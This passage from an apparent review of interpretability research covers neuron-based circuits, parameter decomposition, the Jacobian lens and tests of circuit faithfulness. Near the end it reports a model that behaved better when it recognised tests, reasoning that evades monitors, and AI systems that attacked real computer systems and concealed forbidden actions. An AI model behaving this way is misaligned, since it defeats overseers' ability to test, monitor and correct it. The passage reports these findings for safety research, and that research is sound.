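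A different model and a different kind of node gave the same intermediate step, which is reassuring. But the researchers already knew the six categories when they chose 23 of the 257 neurons, and this probably explains some of the match. The interventions are stronger evidence than the grouping.

### What a neuron adds

If neurons respond to unrelated things, it's surprising that circuits made of them can be read at all. Part of the answer may be that researchers were looking at the wrong end of the neuron. In many current models, a neuron's activation is

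$$a = \mathrm{SiLU}(g \cdot h)\,(u \cdot h),$$

where $h$ is the residual stream and $g$ and $u$ are two directions that the neuron reads. The first factor acts as a gate, since it is close to zero when $g \cdot h$ is well below zero. The second factor can be positive or negative. The neuron then adds $a\,w$ to the stream, where $w$ is a fixed vector. Any number of different texts may activate the neuron, but all it can do is push the stream along $w$ or in the opposite direction.

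*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), written in Anthropic's fellowship programme, examines what neurons contribute. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B adds "John" both for a prompt about a password-cracking tool, John the Ripper, and for one about the author of the fourth Gospel, John. Judged only by those prompts, the neuron looks polysemantic. The automatic description of what activates it doesn't mention the name.

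For some neurons, $w$ itself could mix two concepts, as it does in Bricken and colleagues' one-neuron example. But Shone and Dunlap found that neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

They also addressed two other objections to neurons. The first is that the network seems to represent a concept differently from layer to layer, which would make neurons in different layers hard to compare. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the network. The second is that facts are spread over many neurons. They agreed that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, but those neurons generally stood for concepts related to the fact, so a reader can still follow how the model recalls it.

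How much this helps depends on the kind of circuit. In a trace of one prompt, it may not matter that a neuron has five possible triggers, because the incoming edges show which one was present. In a general circuit the other triggers matter, and they matter even more to someone who wants to use the neuron as a detector. Shone and Dunlap's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026) reports results that fit this distinction. Neurons usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, but generally better than keyword search. For steering, which depends on what a neuron adds, neurons did about as well as trained methods.

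### Sorting a neuron's activity by circuit

In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026), Tigges, Kowal and colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire examined both the input and output sides of neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open *mixture-of-experts* model. Each of its MLP layers contains many small MLPs, called experts, and a router selects a few of them for each token.

They first tested how much of the neurons' activity matters by setting the weakest 92.2% of the selected experts' activations to zero in every run of the model. The model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. Most of a neuron's influence came from activations above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. This could explain some of the earlier confusion, since anyone who labels a neuron from its whole range of activity will read many texts where the neuron hardly affects the output.

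Next they sorted each neuron's activations by the circuits the neuron joined. They traced which earlier neurons caused each activation and which later neurons it affected, then grouped activations with similar connections into *modes*. Most neurons had only one mode, or one that mattered far more than the others. A neuron for Colorado, for example, also had a rare mode for tornadoes. When a neuron has several modes, its connections show which one is active on a given text.

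Researchers normally label the parts and then connect them, but here the connections help determine the labels. A single description of the Colorado neuron would have to cover both places and storms, while two descriptions, one for its role in each subcircuit, can both be simple. So someone can defend neurons as the parts of a circuit and still say that they make sense only within circuits, much as Olah argued about variables in a program.

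The last step was to test the descriptions. AI agents ran experiments on neurons and wrote a description of each, and the researchers checked what another model could do with it:

- **Detection.** The model could tell a passage that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy.
- **Simulation.** It predicted the neuron's activation token by token, where activation was high. Putting the predictions in place of an ablated neuron undid 73% of the damage that was possible to undo.
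- **Writing text.** It wrote passages that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a sample of 10 billion tokens.

The first test is fairly easy. If a neuron responds to Colorado, almost no random passage will mention anything similar, so even a vague description would pass. Simulation is harder because the description has to capture how strongly the neuron responds as well as what it responds to, and errors affect the model's output. Tigges and colleagues also concede that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

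### Cammarata's account of the early evidence

The Goodfire paper was a companion to Nick Cammarata's October 2026 essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, which drew much more attention. Cammarata had co-written *Zoom In*, which introduced superposition using the example of a car feature that seemed to spread into dog neurons. The essay argues that *Zoom In* misread this evidence.

Superposition requires the network to spread the car feature over unrelated neurons and later neurons to recover it from the combination. Cammarata reports that nothing in InceptionV1 does the recovery. On this account, the dog neurons were reusing car-related information in an ordinary way, not holding a car feature in superposition. Cammarata knows of no other published circuit with the right structure.

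*Zoom In* had ruled out that the neuron that responds to cats and cars was detecting something subtle the two have in common. Cammarata now also thinks that this neuron responds to a V shape found in both, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news summary.

The last layer of InceptionV1 was the messiest, with almost no easily interpretable neurons. Cammarata blames problems with the architecture, made worse by weak tools. Improving the architecture, without changing the model's size or training data, made 99–100% of that layer's neurons easily interpretable. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also broadly interpretable. The smaller ones used coarser concepts, such as a single neuron for many kinds of car, rather than packing in unrelated ones. This counts against the idea that networks mix unrelated features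 whenever they run out of neurons. The new networks alone don't show that the original also kept unrelated features separate, so Cammarata retrained the original architecture and followed its least interpretable neurons during training. They seemed to grow into neighbouring concepts rather than arbitrary ones.

Cammarata calls this pattern *recursive generalization*. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the final set of texts might think two of the strings it detects were unrelated.

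A neuron has two *poles*, its positive activations and its negative activations. The essay estimates that about 90% of neuron poles in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. In 2023, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

Cammarata warns that the 90% figure depends on what counts as one job and on how weak an activation one includes. A neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Some of its apparently unrelated activity came just before the word "boat", which the tool missed because it used only earlier text. As with "John", the neuron's job was easier to see from the text that followed than from the text that had activated it.

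### Objections to the neuron results

Several researchers thought the essay claimed too much. Chris Potts of Stanford University called it little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the overall picture. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (2026) also reports that Nanda thinks Cammarata stretches the word "readable" too far. In reply, Cammarata agreed that some people had taken the claims too far, and that it's still an open question how much combinations of neurons matter.

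The tests that Tigges and colleagues published in November weakened Potts's October complaint. Hilton's and Nanda's complaints are harder to answer with tests on single neurons, because a person could have a good description of every neuron in a model and still not know how thousands of them together produce a plan or a lie.

Another objection concerns the choice of texts. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a post on the forum LessWrong, testingthewaters (2026) argues that explanations matter most when they predict what a model will do in unfamiliar situations. A neuron that looks simple on ordinary text may not look simple on jailbreaks, system prompts, nonsense, or puzzles whose rules the model has to learn from the prompt. Shone and Dunlap mention earlier work in which explanations of neurons changed with the dataset. The writing test partly answers the objection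 by showing that some descriptions hold for text more extreme than any in the sample. But it covers only text that fits the description, and the objection is about text that activates the neuron without fitting it.

The most detailed criticism is about sparsity. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 open models must keep per token to limit the rise in prediction error to 2.9%. Within each family of models without mixture-of-experts layers, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but more neurons in total.

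| Family | Model sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

In Gemma 3 the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the total number of neurons grew 36-fold.

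The Goodfire figure also leaves out the shared expert in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which is always on, unlike the experts that the router selects. Tigges and colleagues did not ablate any of it. With the shared expert included, their method keeps about 18% of the active neurons, not 7.8%. Ranking all the neurons together lowers this to 12%. The router may also make neurons look more selective than they are, because it sorts the tokens before they reach the neurons. In two other mixture-of-experts models, sorting the same tokens with a standard clustering method made the neurons look almost as selective. inneratom-ai has not yet checked this in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B.

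These counts are consistent with the 200-neuron circuits, because preserving a model's predictions on all kinds of text takes far more neurons than preserving its choice between "is" and "are". But the counts make it less likely that anyone will read a complete neuron-by-neuron explanation of even one token, and the problem gets worse as models grow. Arora and colleagues say much the same about their own circuits, which is why they built automatic clustering.

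### Splitting the weights into parts

The second approach to circuits without dictionaries starts from the parameters. Activations show what a network represents on a given input, but the weights do the computing, and they stay the same on every input. Single weights make poor parts, however. Consider a matrix that reads the "US state" and "city" directions from the earlier example:

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & 0.8 \\ 1.6 & -1.2 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & 0.8 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 2 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 0.8 & -0.6 \end{pmatrix}.$$

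The input for "US state" at strength 5 is $(3, 4)$, and it gives the output $(5, 0)$, which comes entirely from the first piece. The input for "city" at strength 5 is $(4, -3)$, and it gives $(0, 10)$, entirely from the second. No single number in $W$ can do the work of either piece alone. Reading "US state" takes both numbers in the top row, which contribute 2.4 and −2.4 on the "city" input and cancel to give the 0 in the output. Each piece handles one feature, so on these inputs a researcher could delete the other piece without changing the output.

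*Parameter decomposition* looks for pieces like these. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, set four objectives:

1. The pieces must add up to the network's actual weights.
2. As few pieces as possible should be needed on any one input.
3. On that input, it should be possible to remove the other pieces, wholly or partly and in any combination, without changing the output.
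4. Each piece should be as simple as possible.

In practice, each piece is a column vector times a row vector, as in the example, and belongs to one matrix. There can be more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns, so the method can handle representations in superposition. An extra term makes up any difference between the sum of the pieces and the true weights.

The third objective is the strictest. Suppose a network has one mechanism of strength 1, which it uses on texts about both cooking and sport. A bad decomposition might split it into a cooking piece of strength 1, a sport piece of strength 1, and a correction of −1, which add up to the right total. On a cooking text, the other two pieces look unnecessary, because removing both leaves the output unchanged. But removing only the correction leaves a strength of 2, which is wrong. The third objective rules out this decomposition because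 it requires the output to stay right when any combination of the unnecessary pieces is removed. A feature dictionary isn't protected against this kind of splitting, because its entries don't have to add up to anything in the network.

There are too many combinations of pieces to test them all, so the 2025 version of the method sampled them at random. Random samples tend to miss the worst cases. Suppose ten pieces that look unnecessary each add 1 to the output, and ten others each subtract 1. Removing a random half typically shifts the output by about 2, but removing all ten of the first kind shifts it by 10. Bushnaq and colleagues instead search for the combination whose removal changes the output most, and train the pieces so that removing it changes the output less. They call the method *adversarial parameter decomposition*, or VPD.

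### What parameter decomposition has recovered

The first method of this kind, in *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025), worked on three toy models, including one with features in superposition and one with representations spread over several layers. It needed too much computation for larger networks and was sensitive to its settings. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) introduced a version that needed less computation, was more stable and was better at recovering known mechanisms. Other researchers used parameter decomposition to find the induction heads in a small transformer.

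VPD is the first version that researchers have applied to a whole language model, a small one with four layers and 67 million parameters. It gave a more accurate reconstruction than transcoders did with the same number of active parts. Its parts were about as easy to interpret as those of the transcoders and showed less splitting.

VPD adds most in explaining attention. Attribution graphs need a separate analysis for attention, but VPD splits attention matrices in the same way as MLP matrices. Most of the pieces it found in attention matrices span several heads, which suggests that a single head is often the wrong unit. For instance, one piece on the query side is active on certain forms of the verb "to be". It interacts with a piece on the key side, and together they detect "it" followed by such a verb. This detector is spread across several heads, so studying one head at a time would show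 only part of it.

Bushnaq and colleagues also drew circuits of these pieces for two behaviours: closing brackets and choosing between "his" and "her". As a further test, they rewrote by hand the part of the model that helps predict emotions, and the behaviour changed as they expected. This kind of edit is difficult with a transcoder because its features are not made of the network's parameters, so they don't show which weights to change.

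Parameter decomposition is also relevant to the dispute about neurons. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that networks compress features into overlapping directions in the residual stream but not in their MLP neurons. One reason is that VPD found fewer active pieces in the MLP layers than there are neurons, whereas one would expect more pieces than neurons if the MLPs contained extra mechanisms. This evidence comes from one small model, and Linsefors helped to develop VPD. If the argument is right, neurons could be good nodes for circuits, but the edges would be harder to interpret than the nodes because the signals between neurons would still overlap.

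### Training for small circuits

All these methods take a trained network as it is. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), OpenAI researchers instead changed the training, forcing most of a transformer's weights to zero so that each part connected to only a few others. They then removed as much of the network as they could while keeping its performance on a set of simple tasks. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well. When the researchers removed a circuit and kept the rest of the network, performance collapsed, so the tasks did depend on these few parts.

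*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in these networks can be explained individually, far more than in an ordinary model of 70 million parameters.

A network with few connections predicts text less well than an ordinary network of the same size. The OpenAI researchers found that larger sparse models improve the trade-off between capability and interpretability, but they had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Commercial models are thousands of times larger and were not trained this way. To study existing models, the researchers also trained sparse networks alongside ordinary ones, with linear maps, called *bridges*, that translate between the two networks' activations at each layer. A mixture of sparse and ordinary layers can then still predict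 text well. This shows that the two networks' activations can replace each other, but, as with a transcoder, the ordinary network may compute its activations in a different way.

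## Larger-scale descriptions and the case against a single unit

Circuits built from small parts, such as neurons, features and pieces of weight matrices, can have thousands of nodes and edges. Some researchers think that even a correct circuit like this is often too detailed to be the best explanation. Their best evidence comes from computations that are simpler to describe with something larger, such as a curve that runs through a family of features. Others doubt that any single unit will serve every purpose.

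### Counting characters on a curve

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026; first published in October 2025) studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in fixed-width text. A person can see when a line is nearly full, but the model receives only tokens and has to work out the length. In one prompt, lines have at most 50 characters, and the last line so far is "element with atomic number 13, also called", which has 42. Adding a space and "aluminum" would make 51, so the model should start a new line. If the atomic number is 50 instead, the next word is "tin", which fits because it brings the line to only 46 characters.

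The attribution graph for this prompt has three stages. Features for the width of the previous line and the position in the current line activate features for the number of characters left. These, together with features for the planned next word, activate features that predict a line break.

Two position features were active on the word "called", one for counts of about 35 to 55 and the other for about 45 to 65. The researchers searched for more and found ten such features with overlapping ranges, two or three of them active at a time. This suggested that the features were approximating something continuous. The researchers then averaged the residual stream at each count from 1 to 150. Six dimensions captured 95% of the variance among these averages. The averages lay along a twisting curve, or one-dimensional *manifold*, with the ten features spaced along it. An activation's position along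 the curve gives the model's estimate of the count.

A bent curve is useful because the model has to compare two numbers, the count $c$ and the line width $w$. A simplified version puts both on a circle, with each character taking up 2 degrees. An attention head can rotate the count by 10 degrees, or five characters, before comparing it with the width:

$$\text{score} = \cos\big(2(c + 5 - w)^\circ\big).$$

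The score is highest when $c = w - 5$, which is 45 characters for a width of 50 and 75 for a width of 80, so one fixed rotation detects the approaching end of a line of any width. If the model stored the numbers along straight lines, the head could only multiply them. A count of 42 would then score 2,100 against a width of 50 and 3,360 against a width of 80, even though the wider line has much more room left.

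Gurnee and colleagues found heads that work like this. In the residual stream, the directions for counts and widths have a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25 (1 would mean they point the same way). After one of these *boundary heads* applies its weights, the similarity is close to 1 when the count is slightly below the width. A random head in the same layer showed almost no such pattern. A single boundary head would give similar outputs with 5 or 17 characters left, so the model uses several, each with a different rotation, and their summed output separates all the relevant distances.

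In the last step, the model compares the space left on the line with the length of the next word. It represents these two numbers in nearly perpendicular directions, so each case is like a point on a grid. If 8 characters are left, "aluminum" with its space is at (8, 9) and "tin" with its space is at (8, 4). A straight boundary separates the words that fit from those that don't. When the researchers tried such a boundary on real text, it scored 0.91 at telling line breaks from other tokens, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

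Building the curve was the most complicated part. Each of five heads in the first layer attends to the last line break for a certain number of tokens and then spreads its attention over recent tokens. This gives a rough token count. The head in effect multiplies that count by an average token length of about four characters and adjusts for long or short words. Each head's output lies almost on a straight line, and the curve appears only when the outputs are added.

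Two kinds of test supported this account. Replacing the six-dimensional part of the activation with its average for a different count changed whether the model predicted a line break. The researchers also noticed that some of the counting heads attend to the string "@@" in records of code changes, where it can mark a new starting point for the count. When they inserted "@@" into the aluminum prompt without changing the line's length, the heads attended to it, and this disrupted the prediction of a line break. Most of the 180 two-character strings they tried had only a moderate effect, and the most disruptive were mainly strings found in code.

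### Whether the curve replaces the circuit

Gurnee and colleagues say that a feature graph can be accurate and still impose a "complexity tax". If ten features for the count interact with ten for the width, describing a boundary head can take up to 100 interactions, while the geometric account needs one rotation. The geometric account also gives a reason why the model needs several of these heads, and the researchers correctly predicted the others after finding the first.

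Someone who favours circuits can accept all of this. The geometric account replaces ten nodes with one larger node, but it still describes a circuit, with parts, connections and an order of steps. Certain heads build the curve, others rotate it, and later layers compare the result with the next word.

The researchers also needed the features and the feature graph to work out what larger structure to look for. They had first tried to understand the task with probes and patching, without a feature graph, and made little progress. They didn't know that the model represents the line's width separately from the current count, or that it represents the width only at line breaks. They had also started by using probes to look for the count along a single straight line.

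So far this approach suits quantities that researchers can name and vary, such as a character count. It is much harder to say what curve or surface "deception" would lie on. For the parts of the task that involve meaning, such as choosing "aluminum", Gurnee and colleagues relied entirely on features. They call their result an existence proof and want methods that find such shapes automatically.

### The Jacobian lens

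Another large-scale approach is to identify what a model is representing at a given moment in a form that many of its parts can use. Anthropic researchers introduced the *Jacobian lens* for this purpose in July 2026, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The title refers to a neuroscience theory that information becomes consciously accessible when it enters a shared workspace that many brain processes can read. The researchers take no position on whether models have subjective experience.

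The lens turns an activation in the middle of the model into a ranked list of words. A small change to the residual stream $h_{\ell,t}$, at layer $\ell$ and position $t$, affects the final layer at that position and at later ones. A matrix of slopes, called a Jacobian, describes these effects. The researchers averaged it over 1,000 prompts $p$, over starting positions $t$, and over the same and later positions $s$. If $L$ is the final layer, the result is

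$$J_\ell = \operatorname*{average}_{p,\; t,\; s \ge t}\; \frac{\partial h^{(p)}_{L,s}}{\partial h^{(p)}_{\ell,t}}.$$

They read an activation by multiplying it by $J_\ell$ and then applying the model's final steps, which turn the result into a score for each token in the vocabulary. Each token therefore has its own direction at each layer.

Averaging over prompts separates what a direction generally leads the model to say from what it does on one prompt. Suppose a small push along some direction raises the score for "spider" by 0.2 on each of ten prompts. On one of them, a question about legs, it also raises the score for "8" by 1. The direction seems to mean "8" if we look only at that prompt, but the average increase over all ten is 0.2 for "spider" and only 0.1 for "8".

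### Silent reasoning

One of the test prompts was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". In the middle layers, the lens showed "spider", a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. The researchers then swapped the activation's values along the "spider" and "ant" directions and left the rest of the activation unchanged. The model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions with one unstated step, this kind of swap produced the intended new answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% of the time in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

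These swaps might have worked only because the "spider" direction already contained some of "8". To check this, the researchers also swapped the directions for the answers themselves. Swapping the intermediate concept took effect about 17% earlier, which suggests that the model used the concept before working out the answer. On "(4 + 17) * 2 + 7", the lens showed 21, 42 and 49 rising to the top at successively later layers of Opus 4.5.

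The *J-space* is the researchers' name for the part of an activation that a few of these word directions can reproduce. About 25 directions are active there at a time, and they account for at most 10% of the activation's variance at any layer the researchers measured. When the researchers derived a vector for a concept from the model's activations on a prompt asking about it, the J-space part typically accounted for only 6–7% of the variance.

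For 90 two-step questions, the researchers found a direction for the unstated concept without using the lens, and split it into a J-space part and a remainder. The J-space part typically accounted for 10–15% of the direction's variance, but swapping it changed the answer as intended in 61% of cases. Swapping the remainder did so in 28% of cases, and in only 6% when the researchers held the concept's J-space values at their normal level. Share of variance is therefore a poor guide to importance, which is a reason for caution about dictionaries that explain most of the variance in a model's activations.

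Ablating the ten strongest word directions at each position, over a wide band of layers, reduced accuracy on two-step questions to nearly zero. The same ablation hardly affected sentiment classification or multiple-choice questions. Accuracy on maths problems fell much less when the model could write out its working, presumably because it no longer had to hold the intermediate steps internally.

### Contents without a history

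The lens provides some of what people want from an account of a model's thoughts. It needs one matrix per layer rather than a dictionary with millions of entries, and its output is already in words, so nobody has to label it. But the list doesn't show how the model produced its contents. "Spider" appears in the middle layers, and the swap shows that the answer depends on it. Neither result shows which heads and neurons turned "spins webs" into "spider", or how "spider" led to 8. The averaging deliberately removes how the concept is used on one prompt, which is much of what a circuit is supposed to explain.

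A concept's presence doesn't show that the model is using it, either. When the researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 several tasks involving Spanish passages, "Spanish" appeared in the lens about equally often in all of them. They then swapped it for "French". Asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model changed its answer from Gabriel García Márquez to Victor Hugo, but asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The lens reading alone doesn't distinguish these cases, just as a list of features doesn't show whether a network's output depends on $A$ or on $B$.

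The model can also compute things that do not appear in the lens. The researchers returned to the line-break task with eleven passages. When Sonnet 4.5 continued the text, it broke lines at about the right place, but no character counts appeared in the lens. Swapping the directions for numbers in the forties with those for the sixties did not change the line breaks. When the researchers asked how long the line was, numbers did appear, and the same swap changed the answer from 46 to 65. Someone who looked only at the lens would have missed the counting that Gurnee and colleagues traced through heads and features in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

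Some of these limits may come from the current version of the lens, which covers only concepts that have a single token and gives mostly noise in the first third of the model. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report an improved version, the *J++ lens*, which sorts activations into clusters, fits a matrix to each and learns to discard the clusters that give poor readings. In their tests, it showed the intermediate steps of reasoning more reliably. A better lens would list the contents more accurately, but connecting them would still require something else.

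The claim that these contents form a workspace is partly about connections. If many processes can read the same representation, one swap should work for all of them. Replacing the representation of "France" with that of "China" changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent to match. In 192 such trials with countries, months, animals and numbers, the swap produced the intended answer 76 times, or 101 times at double strength. The researchers also found that the word directions line up with the input weights of later parts of the model more broadly than other directions do. These findings describe the model's wiring at a much larger scale than a graph of one prompt does.

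### Wiring and population states in neuroscience

Neuroscientists have a similar disagreement about brains. One tradition, named after the physiologist Charles Sherrington, explains cognition by neurons and the specific connections between them, much as Sherrington explained reflexes. The other, named after the physicist John Hopfield, explains it by the joint activity of populations of neurons. In this view, the state of a population is a point in a high-dimensional space, and thinking consists of moving through such a space or transforming one space into another.

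The two traditions give different accounts of how a monkey judges which way a field of dots is drifting. On the Sherringtonian account, neurons that respond to motion send signals to neurons that add up the evidence, and the monkey moves its eyes when the total reaches a threshold. But many neurons in the second group don't add up evidence individually, and the buildup of evidence is clear only when researchers combine their activity. The Hopfieldian account explains the judgment by the path that the population's state takes, and single neurons matter only through their contribution to that path.

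The curve for character counts fits the Hopfieldian tradition well, since no single head or feature contains it. Yet Gurnee and colleagues explained how the model uses the curve by finding particular heads and examining their weights, which is closer to the Sherringtonian tradition. They could do both because every connection in an artificial network can be inspected, while neuroscientists usually record from a sample of neurons without knowing all their connections. Researchers studying language models therefore have less need to choose between the two traditions. Neuroscientists have also looked for ways to reconcile the two, including at a 2023 workshop at the CCN conference.

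Hopfieldians want to identify representations and also to explain how the brain transforms one into another. By that standard, a list of words from the Jacobian lens is incomplete, while the rotation in the boundary heads is the kind of explanation they are looking for.

### DeepMind's change of direction

Pluralists think that the right unit depends on the question. The line-break study is a good example, because Gurnee and colleagues described the same character count in four ways. Features helped them get oriented, the six-dimensional space was best for interventions, the curve showed how the model builds and uses the count, and a set of 150 probes helped them analyse individual heads.

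The two best-known interpretability teams have since moved in this direction, mostly for practical reasons. Google DeepMind's team had already lowered the priority of dictionaries. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) then announced that the team had given up the goal of fully reverse-engineering networks. It would instead work directly on safety problems, start with the simplest methods, and judge progress by measurable tasks. They describe reverse-engineering as one bet among several and think an additional researcher would probably achieve more elsewhere, but they don't say it is useless or should stop.

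They give several reasons for thinking that full reverse-engineering is still far off. Two are superposition, especially across layers, and the reconstruction error of dictionaries, which shows no sign of disappearing. Defenders of circuits reply that both problems may come from a poor choice of parts. Cammarata argues that researchers can study a network's own neurons and circuits without untangling them first, and that this is much more promising than the field had feared. That approach would avoid the reconstruction error, though larger models would still need larger circuits.

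A third reason is self-repair. When researchers ablate one part of a network, other parts may compensate, which makes the result misleading. The reply is stronger here because a circuit can include the backup parts, as Wang and colleagues' circuit for GPT-2 small did, but researchers have to discover those parts first.

The hardest problem for circuits is that an attribution graph covers one token, while current models write at length, use tools and act over many turns. Defenders of circuits could trace just the tokens where a model makes an important choice, and Cammarata expects AI agents to run the experiments at scale. Both suggestions are sensible, but someone still has to find the important tokens and combine the results.

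Nanda and colleagues also argue that partial understanding is often enough. Before Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5, its rate of misaligned behaviour on existing tests had dropped to 0% because the model had become better at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted a direction for this awareness from its activations, the rate rose to about 8%. They did not need a full account of the mechanism to do this. The best direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and dictionaries did no better.

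But Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to tell whether such a change comes from reduced awareness of the test or from a side effect of the intervention. Knowing which later parts of the model use the direction would help distinguish the two. In a short note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), Goel, Kauvar and Turner report that a feature's downstream connections predict whether it will steer behaviour. Steering may therefore work better when the circuit is known, even though it doesn't require one.

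A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objects more generally to judging research by its usefulness, arguing that the most important discoveries, such as Newton's and Darwin's, seldom come with a plan for how they will help. Nanda and colleagues leave room for curiosity, but they recommend a fixed period of exploration, ideally about two weeks, followed by a test on a concrete task. The line-break study suggests that such tests needn't have any direct connection to safety, since its "@@" experiment was a real test of understanding on a task of no practical importance.

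### Anthropic's change of direction

Anthropic's team, which had done much of the work on features and attribution graphs, announced a similar change a year later. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team's main aim had been to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. The team now gives more weight to research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and to describing models at different levels of abstraction.

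One of Lindsey's reasons is that written reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide to what models do. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Developers therefore need monitors that read activations directly, and tracing circuits for every token of every conversation would be far too slow. Defenders of circuits make the more modest claim that tracing circuits can reveal what a monitor would miss. A monitor based on the Jacobian lens would not have detected the character counting, and it might miss a harmful computation in the same way.

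Another reason is the need to investigate incidents. Claude and other systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Investigators want to know what the model was representing when it acted, and what in its context led to the decision. A lens or a feature dictionary may answer the first question, but the second is about a cause, so answering it requires at least part of a circuit. The useful nodes in that circuit may be as large as an instruction in the prompt or a step in a plan.

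## Whether a circuit matches what the network does

An investigator who uses a circuit to trace a harmful action back to one line of a prompt needs to know whether the model took the steps the circuit shows. Researchers test this by removing parts of the network and seeing whether the output changes as the circuit implies, since there is no source code to check the circuit against. They can do this in several ways, and a circuit can pass one test and fail another.

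### Four tests and a backup path

Most of the usual tests appear in the work by Wang and colleagues on the circuit that picks "Mary". Let $M$ be the whole model, $C$ the circuit, and $F(C)$ the average preference for the right answer when researchers ablate everything outside $C$. If $M \setminus K$ is the model without the parts in $K$, the tests are:

- *Sufficiency*: the circuit can do the task alone, so $|F(M)-F(C)|$ is small.
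- *Necessity*: the model can't do the task without the circuit, so $F(M\setminus C)$ is close to zero.
- *Completeness*: removing the same parts from the circuit and from the model has the same effect, so $|F(C\setminus K)-F(M\setminus K)|$ is small for every set $K$ of parts in the circuit.
- *Minimality*: every part $v$ matters, so for each one there is some set $K$ of other parts for which $|F(C\setminus K)-F(C\setminus (K\cup\{v\}))|$ is large.

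Many papers call the first of these faithfulness, although it compares only outputs.

Suppose a model has three parts, P, Q and R. It scores 4 if P or Q is working and 0 if neither is, and R does nothing.

| Circuit | Circuit alone | Model without the circuit | Largest completeness gap | Largest effect of its least useful part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| P and Q | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
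| P, Q and R | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The circuit with only P is sufficient and minimal, but it fails the other two tests. Removing P leaves the circuit empty, with a score of 0, while the model still scores 4 by using Q. The circuit with all three parts fails only minimality. Removing P alone from the circuit with P and Q changes nothing because Q takes over, so the minimality test first removes Q and then measures what P adds.

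The table would be the same if Q did nothing until P failed, like the backup name movers in GPT-2 small. So even when a circuit passes all four tests, a researcher may not know whether Q took part in an ordinary run. To find out, the researcher has to measure what Q contributes while P is working.

Wang and colleagues' circuit kept 87% of the model's preference for "Mary", a gap of 0.46 out of 3.56. They also tried a simpler circuit without the backup heads, the negative name movers and a few others. Its gap was only 0.1, so it looked better on sufficiency alone, even though it was less complete. Removing random sets of heads, or whole types of head, revealed that the simpler circuit was incomplete but did not reveal the same problem in the full one.

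A circuit of 26 heads has 67 million possible sets to remove, so the researchers also ran a search that built $K$ one step at a time to maximize the completeness gap. The gap reached 3.09, almost as large as the model's whole preference for "Mary", and the simpler circuit did about as badly. The sets causing these failures usually mixed several types of head, and the researchers could not explain them.

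### How the choice of ablation moves the score

All these scores depend on what researchers substitute for the parts they remove. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) reviewed seven earlier studies and found that no two used the same procedure. It then recalculated the 87% figure in other reasonable ways.

Wang and colleagues had removed whole heads by replacing their activations with averages. Removing individual connections instead gave a median score well over 100%, meaning the circuit favored "Mary" more strongly than the full model did. Using activations from another prompt instead of averages tended to lower the score. Ablating at every token position, rather than leaving each head in the circuit intact at the positions where it performs its function, also tended to lower it. Some combinations gave scores below zero, meaning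 the circuit favored "John".

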